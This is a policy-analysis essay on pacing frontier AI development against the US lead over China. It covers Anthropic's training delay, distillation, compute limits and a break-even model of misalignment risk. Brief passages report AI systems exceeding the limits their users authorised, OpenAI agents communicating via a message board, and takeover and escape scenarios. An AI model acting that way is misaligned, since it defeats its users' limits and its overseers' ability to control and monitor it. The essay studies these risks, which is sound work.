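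OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is closer to how the strategy is supposed to work, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public could use the model. But the decision came soon after the September accident, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have been as strict if the accident had not happened.

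Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. He compares AI developers to distance runners, who may finish sooner if they don't sprint at the start. If a steadier pace prevents enough accidents, it may not slow a company down overall, and the company would not need a lead to adopt it. But developers must choose their pace before they know whether an accident will happen, and one that takes risks may be lucky long enough to get ahead.

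### Delays without an accident

Most of the known examples come from Anthropic. In 2022 it held back an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that the decision had real commercial consequences.

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rival companies were hurrying out models of their own, and Amodei was completing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered further tests anyway. After almost a week, the team concluded the model was less powerful than feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg.

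Anthropic's written rules required it to add protections before releasing a model that could substantially help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. If the protections weren't ready, the company had to find a temporary solution, such as weakening the model or postponing the release.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The strategy of gaining a lead and then using it for safety thus became company policy, but the lead required is not specifically over China. If OpenAI is close behind, Anthropic has no duty to pause, even if Chinese companies are far behind.

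Anthropic did delay a release later that year. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, apart from a preview in April, and had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months. He presumably meant its lead over other American companies. This is the clearest case of a developer using its lead for safety, although the only evidence for the size of that lead is Amodei's own estimate. Anthropic's employees could already use the model before the preview, so the delay did more to protect the public from misuse than to prevent accidents during internal deployment.

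### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a second essay on pacing and announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no safety or security incident prompted it. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment before starting.

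Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to teams working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

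Anthropic's second measure is to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait gives people time to study a model before it is used to build its successor. Two weeks may not be enough, since OpenAI noticed its agents using a message board in late May and still had not dealt with the problem by July.

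Amodei wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait longer, for 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He also proposes that companies assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally. Under his plan, regulators could block a model if its capabilities had passed a certain threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Outsiders can't easily check the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to continue. *Same Song, New Ticker* still argues that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus, filed on 26 October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risks.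 A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may simply have finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage of training them.

The evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit could settle such questions if they had enough access. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, says that AI companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. But METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

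Given that finding, even if the delay stopped all progress for six of the 52 weeks in a year, Anthropic would still be developing its models almost 1.8 times as fast as before (2 × 46/52). It is slowing down only compared with how fast it could go.

The delay may also have cost Anthropic little money. It had raised $81 billion in its listing 11 days before the essay appeared, and its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of publication. That rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the company also joined a major share index that day, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic also had new products to sell, having released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. But it has paused the general release of further frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

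Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's call for pacing in September, as had Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The releases show that Anthropic's delay didn't cause a general slowdown, but they don't prove that Google was careless, since a company can test a model properly and still launch it. OpenAI's leaders responded to the second essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become.

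### The nearest rivals are American

Amodei notes that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. Chinese companies are about seven months behind, so OpenAI or Google is most likely to overtake Anthropic during a pause. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that only Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate progress at the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position.

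The table shows what share of a lead a delay would use up if the leader made no progress during it and rivals kept their pace. The three-month lead represents one American company's lead over another. The other two represent the current American lead over China and the lead Aschenbrenner hoped for.

| Length of delay | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 7% | 2% |
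| Six weeks | 46% | 20% | 6% |
| 90 days | 99% | 42% | 12% |
| Six months | 200% | 86% | 25% |
| One year | 400% | 171% | 50% |

If Anthropic acted alone, the first column would matter most. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, even if China fell two years behind. The 14-day and 90-day waits would use up less of the lead than the table suggests, because researchers could keep working with older models, but the loss would recur with each new frontier model.

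Commercial pressure also discourages American developers from using their lead for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, investors and staff, while Chinese companies earn far less. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the present danger on a few lightly regulated American companies racing for market share and investors' money. He adds that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

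Even a company that worries about safety may keep developing AI because of its American rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that Anthropic believes AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, and a 60% chance if another company does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance to 60%. Any other developer that considers itself the most careful could make the same argument. If they all do, none stops, although a joint slowdown might raise the chance of a good outcome above 80%.

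OpenAI's troubles may have given Anthropic some of its room to delay. The same commenter notes that accidents forced OpenAI to slow down by about as much that autumn. He also suspects that both companies worry less about China now that they have made distillation harder. If he is right, reduced pressure from OpenAI and from China both contributed to the delay, but we can't tell from the timing how much each mattered.

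The lead over China would matter much more if American companies slowed down together. None of them would then fall behind the others, and the first column of the table would no longer apply. But companies that agree among themselves to limit progress may break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. A waiting period required by law would solve this problem because it would apply to every American developer. The maximum length of the wait could then depend on the size of the lead over China.

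So far, the federal government has mostly used the lead as an argument for speed. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had argued that "every month counts" because the United States was only six to nine months ahead, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

### How large a lead is enough?

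Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, doubts that American policymakers will ever consider their lead large enough to use some of it for safety. Several people told Qian on a visit to Washington that stricter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but none could say how far ahead it would have to be. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", a goal that doesn't specify when to stop widening it.

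Qian attributes this partly to fear. Tests have consistently shown China behind, but people who worry about losing the race can always find another area where China looks strong, such as electricity, data or talent. Many of these strengths would make little difference during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips needed to use the extra power for computing. It also has many talented researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

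In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes the related objection that Amodei's first essay doesn't define which lead matters or how long it has to last. A country can lead in model capabilities, hacking, drones or the use of AI in factories. Without a definition, nobody can tell when the United States has enough of a lead.

Policymakers can still have good reason to worry about a small lead. A seven-month lead is too short for a one-year slowdown if Chinese developers keep their speed, but it is long enough for a six-week delay and probably for a single 90-day wait. Whether a lead is large enough depends on how much time the safety work needs, so a small lead can be a good reason to put off some proposals but not others.

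Anthropic's delay is a small counterexample to Qian's prediction, since the company began spending time on safety while still calling for a larger lead. In the second essay, Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. A government could go further by stating in advance how many months of lead it needs, how it will measure them and how much of a slowdown they would allow. Aschenbrenner does at least name a target, two years. If the United States reached such a target and then asked for a larger lead before slowing down, Qian's argument would look much stronger.

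## Would Chinese developers overtake if American developers slowed down?

If American developers stopped and Chinese developers carried on at their present speed, the Chinese developers would close a seven-month gap in seven months. Several American politicians expect a slowdown to end the American lead. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He predicts the same result from much milder measures, warning that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). David Sacks drew a similar lesson from the launch of Kimi K3, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster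 Than Before*.

These warnings, like Amodei's about slowing down by more than the lead, assume that Chinese developers would keep advancing just as fast without new, better American models to learn from.

### A follower with less to follow

Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare Chinese AI to a water-skier behind a speedboat. The skier may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does.

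In December 2026, ChinaTalk applied this idea to an American slowdown. Chinese developers save time through drafting, and they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. The article concludes that the United States could slow down and keep more of its lead than many people think, and might not need China's agreement first. If so, a slowdown would hold down the capability of the systems in both countries, which is k in the expected-cost formula.

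MTS Live's *America First* points out that some of the people who say China would overtake a slower America also say that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. Both claims can be true only if Chinese developers could keep advancing without new American models to copy. The essay calls this argument speculative and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones.

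Some Chinese executives also think that copying has limits. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report saying he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but was unlikely to let ByteDance surpass the leader. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Following a leader can even influence what a company works on. A source told the newsletter that DeepSeek would probably be developing self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

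The steady gap is weaker evidence because it has several possible explanations. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* attributes it to repeated rounds of distillation, each taking a few months. Epoch AI thinks the gap has stayed steady because the difference in compute has not changed much. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* points to data suppliers, who sell to Chinese companies once exclusive deals with other customers expire. These explanations imply different responses to an American slowdown. If compute explains the gap, Chinese developers could keep improving at nearly their usual speed.

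Chinese developers also do their own research, so they would still overtake if American developers stopped for long enough. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American developers. Suppose American developers stopped completely and China could learn nothing more from them. In the worst case for China, its models would barely improve for about six months, until its own research had caught up with what it had already copied. It would then need another seven months to reach the American level. Catching up would therefore take about 13 months, rather than the seven that the current gap suggests. It might take even longer, because the 13 months come from a comparison of compute, and Chinese developers also rely on methods that Americans invent.

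### Limits on compute or automated research

ChinaTalk first considers government limits on AI companies' compute or on their use of AI to automate AI research. It expects the United States would lose much of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it.

A limit on compute costs less than one might expect because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. At 3.25 months per doubling, the rate implied by IFP's figures, halving American compute would cost 3.25 months of the lead that compute provides. The effect on the actual gap depends on how much of that lead distillation wins back. It could save Chinese developers a fixed 6.5 months, or it could always save them half of the lead:

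| American compute relative to Chinese | Lead from compute alone | Gap if distillation saves 6.5 months | Gap if distillation saves half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (today) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |
| Twice | 3.3 months | China 3.3 months ahead | 1.6 months |

Copying can't save a fixed amount when American developers make large cuts to their compute, because copying alone can't take a developer past the model it copies. It is more plausible that copying saves a constant share, in which case American developers could give up half their compute and still be almost five months ahead.

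The table assumes that Chinese compute stays the same. If it doubled every year while American compute stayed at half its present level, the two countries would have equal compute after three years. A limit on American companies might speed up Chinese growth, because chipmakers and data centres would look for other customers. The policy would therefore need strict export controls, and the limit would have to rise over time or expire.

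Restricting automated research could reduce the American lead more. Epoch AI expects American companies to benefit most from automating research, because they can run more copies of better models, and thinks this could widen their lead even if the difference in compute stayed the same. A restriction would give up that growing advantage while leaving Chinese companies free to automate. Chinese companies have also concentrated their distillation on the skills they would need to automate research. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax's distillation campaign, which focused on programming by agents, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure.

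### Holding finished models back

American companies could instead keep developing at full speed but test each finished model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk notes that this isn't pacing, since capabilities would grow as fast as before. It expects the gap between American and Chinese developers, counting unreleased models, to stay about the same or widen.

Suppose that Chinese models are seven months behind and that American companies, which until now released every model as soon as it was ready, start holding each one for six months. The public then sees no new American models for six months, after which they appear at the usual rate again. Let s be the share of Chinese progress that depends on new public American models. During the wait, Chinese developers make 6 × (1 − s) months of progress. The shares in the table are assumptions, not estimates:

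| Assumed share, s | Chinese progress during the wait | Gap to the best released American model | Gap to the best unreleased one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| 25% | 4.5 months | 2.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 100% | None | 7 months | 13 months |

Chinese developers never overtake in this example, even if they need nothing from the Americans, because American companies keep improving the models they hold back. But the American and Chinese models on the market would be much closer in capability. With a share of 50%, American companies could hold their models for 14 months before a Chinese model became the best that anyone could buy. If American companies stopped development for six months instead, they would have nothing better in reserve, and the third column would show the whole gap.

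The real share is probably lower at first, because Chinese developers have not yet matched the American models of the past seven months and could keep learning from those for a while. The loss also could not grow indefinitely, since drafting saves them only about six or seven months in total. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of it. The same question applies to anyone who relies on distillation to make a slowdown safe.

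American developers also can't count the same benefit from both blocking distillation and delaying releases. They are already trying to block distillation. If they succeed, the gap should widen, but Chinese developers would then depend less on American releases, so a later delay would take much less away from them, and s would be smaller. The extra lead would still be useful in a slowdown.

Longer waits would cost American companies revenue, since they would be selling older models. ChinaTalk doubts that all of that revenue would go to Chinese companies. But Chinese models are often cheaper, and customers have less reason to pay for an American one if it is only a month or two ahead.

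The added safety is also limited, because a later release date doesn't prevent accidents inside the company, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### An early test

The events of late 2026 partly test the drafting argument, because American companies made distillation harder and the government restricted chip rentals. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the chip rule took effect on 19 November. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

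Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the two measures affect different stages of the work. Obstacles to distillation soon slow companies' updates to existing models, while a shortage of compute mainly delays the large training runs behind new flagships. If drafting matters as much as ChinaTalk argues, Chinese updates should fall further behind before the chip rule has its full effect.

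The first signs are consistent with this but far from conclusive. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index. But the index had just changed its tests in a way that hurt the Chinese models slightly, and a gap in points is weak evidence of how many months behind they are. It will also be hard to separate the effects of two measures that began so close together.

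### What ordinary safety rules cost

Johnson's warning about regulation applies to rules that are not meant to slow anyone down. Scott Alexander estimates the cost of such rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looks at two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal law. These mostly require large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

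Alexander puts the cost of the tests at about $25 million a year, based on the budgets of two non-profits that do similar work. He expects training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He adds another 1% for rules that campaigners might seek next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With the total at 2%, an American model that could have been ten times as large as China's best would be about 9.8 times as large.

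At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, that shortens the lead by about three days. If Alexander's 1% should have been 10%, the lead would shrink by about two weeks. By comparison, he cites an IFP calculation that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American compute advantage to about twofold. If the advantage started at tenfold, that would shorten the lead by about seven and a half months.

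In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these points but not the conclusion. He argues that a company can't confine safety rules to a separate team with its own budget, because the rules create meetings, approvals and legal doubts that slow everyone else down. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in its legal department, and he thinks they slow the business by far more than 2.5%. He also worries that compliance work will deter talented young researchers and that rules tend to grow once adopted.

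Krishnan doesn't estimate how much this friction would slow an AI company. His Facebook example shows how many lawyers the company employs, but not how much faster it would move without them. One of his readers doubts his point about talent, because many strong researchers have chosen Anthropic partly for its caution.

Friction could still matter more than higher training costs because its effect accumulates. A 2% increase in the cost of every model would shorten the American lead once, by about three days. If rules made American progress 10% slower, the leader would lose 1.2 months every year, and a seven-month lead would last almost six years against a follower that kept its speed. If they made it 25% slower, the lead would last a little over two years. Friction would have to be more than ten times Alexander's figure to use up the lead that quickly, and the follower would slow down too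 because it benefits from the leader's progress.

The rules might also help the United States. Alexander argues that the stronger security used to contain misaligned AI also keeps out Chinese spies, and that tracking where chips go would make them harder to smuggle. Modest rules might also prevent the much harsher regulation that could follow a small accident. Krishnan adds that companies have to do much of this work anyway to make reliable products.

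Neither Alexander's figure of 1% to 2% nor Krishnan's reply covers the effect of a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days. Alexander also excludes rules on how schools, hospitals and other businesses use AI. He thinks these rules could hurt the United States more, since China hopes to win by applying AI widely.

### Where the drafting argument could fail

Holding models back protects the lead only if nobody steals them. A six-month wait gives spies up to six more months to copy the unreleased weights. If they succeeded, a Chinese developer would have the leader's model at once, and the ten-month true gap in the 50% example would disappear, though the developer would still need enough chips to run many copies. Krishnan thinks theft does not drive Chinese progress now and notes that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars. But a delay would make those weights more valuable to steal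 and would not stop ideas from leaking.

Chinese developers could also make more discoveries of their own. DeepSeek has invented methods that make models more efficient. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvements to changes in the model's design and denies that they came from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. According to Epoch AI, a developer with little compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods or using distillation. Of these, only inventing better methods could take it past the leader.

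Epoch AI considers it unlikely that Chinese developers would overtake while American companies have more compute for experiments. Google and OpenAI developed the modern language model and the reasoning model, and American companies can copy methods that Chinese ones publish. A slowdown would weaken this argument if it limited American experiments. A slowdown might also push Chinese companies towards original research, which may have been the aim of Zhang's ban on distillation. But they would start with fewer people. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

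China's shortage of domestic chips is the main obstacle to its independent progress, and it probably won't end soon. Rented compute makes up almost a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type of fast memory that South Korean companies introduced in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Analysts told Lin that Huawei's chips might partly fill the gap by 2027, while Alexander expects China to need about a decade to solve its shortage. A one-year slowdown would probably end well before China had enough chips of its own, but a ten-year slowdown might not.

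Recursive self-improvement could matter much sooner. Once a Chinese model is good enough to do AI research, its developer can use it to find new methods and depends less on American ones. Small differences in timing could then become large differences in capability. If automated research made progress five times as fast, a Chinese company that began two months before its American rivals would make ten months of progress, at today's pace, before they started. Krishnan therefore thinks rules that slow developers down would do the most harm in a close race with recursive self-improvement.

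Even then, the first developer to start might not stay ahead. A commenter on Krishnan's essay argues that if several developers reach this stage within months of each other, the one whose systems improve fastest will eventually lead, unless the first can hold the others back, for example by buying up the chips. American companies have far more chips to run automated researchers on, so they might recover from a late start, but only if they still had that advantage after the slowdown and were free to use it.

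## How bad would losing the lead be, compared with a misaligned AI?

A slowdown might let Chinese developers overtake American ones. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be. Americans should accept a good deal of risk of misalignment to stay ahead if a Chinese lead would be almost as bad as losing control of AI. But if it would be only somewhat worse than an American lead, even a modest gain in safety could justify slowing down.

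American officials tend to treat losing the lead as a total loss. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, thinks that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). When Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to put AI into more of their systems, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote him as an example of the thinking they oppose.

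### A break-even calculation

Let r be the chance of a misalignment catastrophe and q the chance that China ends up leading. Let v be the share of the future's value that humanity would lose under a Chinese lead, compared with an American one. If v is 0, it makes no difference who leads. If v is 1, a Chinese lead is as bad as the catastrophe, which destroys everything of value. (Enmity plays a similar part in the race models.) The expected value of the future is

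(1 − r)(1 − qv)

Suppose that racing means r = 20% and q = 10%, while slowing down means r = 10% and q = 30%. The better choice then depends on v:

| v | Racing | Slowing down | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.784 | 0.846 | Slowing down |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.765 | Slowing down, barely |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | Racing |

The two choices are equally good when v is about 0.53. With the subscript 1 for racing and 2 for slowing down, the break-even value is

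v* = (r₁ − r₂) / [(1 − r₂)q₂ − (1 − r₁)q₁]

All these numbers are invented, and changing r or q can matter as much as changing v. If slowing down raised q to only 20%, the break-even value of v would be 1, and racing would be better only for someone who considers a Chinese lead worse than the catastrophe. If slowing down reduced r to only 18%, the break-even value would be 0.12, and racing would be better even for someone who saw little difference between the two countries.

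The formula also assumes that r doesn't depend on who leads. Amodei disagrees, and Bauschard quotes his claim that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". If a leading Chinese project had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever the Americans had done before, the break-even value would fall from 0.53 to 0.25. With a 30% chance, it would fall to 0.36. The tests of deception don't support a difference that large, since Google's models did about as badly as the Chinese ones, but those tests hardly covered the behaviour that could cause a catastrophe.

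### Could a lead become permanent?

People who share the same opinion of the Chinese government can still disagree about v, because they disagree about how long a lead would last. A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Let p be the chance that a Chinese lead would turn into one, and w the share of the future's value that humanity would lose if it did. Leaving aside the smaller harm from a temporary lead,

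v = p × w

For someone who thinks permanent Chinese dominance would destroy 80% of the future's value, v is 0.72 if p is 90%, but only 0.2 if p is 25%. With the numbers in the table, that person should favor racing in the first case and slowing down in the second.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives reasons for a high p. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vast number of extremely capable AI copies working together. If one country's military controlled it and nobody else had anything similar, he thinks other countries would be helpless. Swarms of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army, and he expects other countries' own drones and cyber defences to work only if they come from comparably powerful AI. Since each generation of AI can help build the next, the leader might also pull further ahead until nobody could catch up.

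Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would still stop one great power from conquering another. AI might make it possible to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country might also take over others gradually through surveillance and propaganda, leaving no clear moment to threaten retaliation. He admits that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

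Arbel and Tokson doubt that an ordinary lead could last. AI companies learn quickly from each other, sometimes just by seeing that something is possible. OpenAI revealed very little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. They conclude that a country could win permanently only by using its lead to disable its rival, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They also note that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so hacking alone would not easily disable them.

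They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. These leads depend on factories and practical know-how that are much harder to copy than software. AI depends on the same chipmaking machines, so a lead in AI might last longer than the rapid spread of ideas suggests. But this dependence mostly protects the United States. China would have to keep its lead over a rival with far more computing power, unless a long slowdown had removed that advantage first. So it makes sense to assign a lower p to a Chinese lead than to an American one.

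A lead also has to last long enough for an army to use it. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for its secret networks. It cites reports that the military planned operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new capability, such as better control of drone swarms, within weeks. These claims are compatible because Anthropic is worried about China, and Graylin believes Chinese agencies face much shorter delays. For military use, a brief Chinese lead could therefore be worth more than an American one of the same length.

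Anthropic uses its own Mythos Preview as an example of what a short lead could do. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. It could have used the system to get deeper into American infrastructure. That would have been a serious loss, but probably a temporary one. The United States got Mythos first, and it has not come close to dominating China as a result.

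The strongest argument that a lead could become decisive is recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson think it would have to produce exponential growth to make a lead permanent, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it. In that case, a follower could catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. Nobody has enough evidence to settle this. Faster self-improvement also makes a catastrophe from misaligned AI more likely, because people would have less time to understand each system before it built the next.

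Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that advanced AI might escape human control, yet when he writes about China he assumes it will obey the Chinese government. Both dangers can be real, since Amodei does not know which will occur, but they are likely to rise together. Suppose very fast progress makes a Chinese lead permanent and also doubles r, to 40% for racing and 20% for slowing down. The break-even value is then 1.11, so slowing down is better even if a Chinese lead would mean losing everything. Racing could still be better if fast progress also made the lead much easier to lose. If slowing down raised q to 50%, the break-even value would drop back to 0.59.

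### What would humanity lose under Chinese dominance?

Dictators have always needed people to spy on their subjects and punish them, and some of those people refuse or rebel. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities. China also exports such technology to other autocracies. Amodei thinks a more capable system could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never said so openly. It might then be impossible to remove the government from power.

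Only part of this harm belongs in v. Amodei thinks that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China, and that the world could split into several autocratic blocs even if none of them overpowered the others. An autocracy doesn't need the world's best AI to control its own population, because that population has no powerful AI to resist with. An American lead might therefore do little for people in China, so v is mainly the loss of freedom elsewhere.

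How much China would interfere in other countries depends on its foreign policy. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a powerful China is to be feared only if it is aggressive and threatens other countries. It also criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and push both into an arms race. But a government's past restraint may be a poor guide to what it would do with overwhelming power, since it has never had such power.

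Even if China dominated the world, most people might still be materially well off. AI could help a central government avoid the economic disasters that planned economies have suffered. A government that nobody could overthrow would also have less reason to punish harmless criticism. But dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control just because they felt secure, and freedom to criticise is worth much less if criticism can't change anything.

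The long-term loss could be larger. Over the past few centuries, people have come to care more about groups whose interests earlier societies ignored, partly through open argument. A small leadership with the power to settle moral questions permanently might also make its own mistakes permanent. Anyone who expects the future to contain vastly more people than the past has reason to give this a lot of weight. A comfortable but stagnant world could fall far short of the best possible one, so w could be high even without widespread misery. Whether an American-led world would do much better depends on who controlled its AI.

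### What Chinese officials and scholars say they want

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's president called AI a new engine of economic growth and said it should remain under human control at all times, according to the state news agency's transcript, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026). He said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country". He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and presented a new international AI organisation, based in Shanghai, as an answer to their needs. He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reads this as a complaint about American chip controls.

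Chinese scholars make similar points. Sixteen scientific societies issued a joint statement opposing "technological hegemony" and "exclusive 'small circles'", according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without one dominating the other. Experts quoted in Chen's (2026) *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* say that winning would not protect anyone from shared risks.

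State media published the last two articles. All these statements also suit a country that is behind, which gains from open research and rules against monopolies and might lose interest in both if it took the lead. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has written about AI in more competitive terms, calling it the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint. In the same essay, he warns that hostile forces could use AI against China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

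Chen's concern for the Communist Party's power matters to both r and v. A government so worried about losing control has a strong reason to stop an AI system that might disobey it. China's internet regulator has warned that future AI could make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources on its own and compete with humans for control. The same concern gives the government a reason to use obedient AI against its critics. Someone could therefore expect China to be more careful about misalignment than Amodei expects and still consider a Chinese lead very harmful. So far, the fear of disobedient AI has not led China to slow down. According to Mint, Chinese researchers still see the danger as distant, partly because American companies would meet it first.

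Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, whom the KPBS article also quotes, thinks each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokehold over it. This goal is more modest than world domination, and both countries could achieve it. But the two goals are hard to tell apart from outside, because a country that only wants security would also build chips, weapons and better models.

### Is there one race with one winner?

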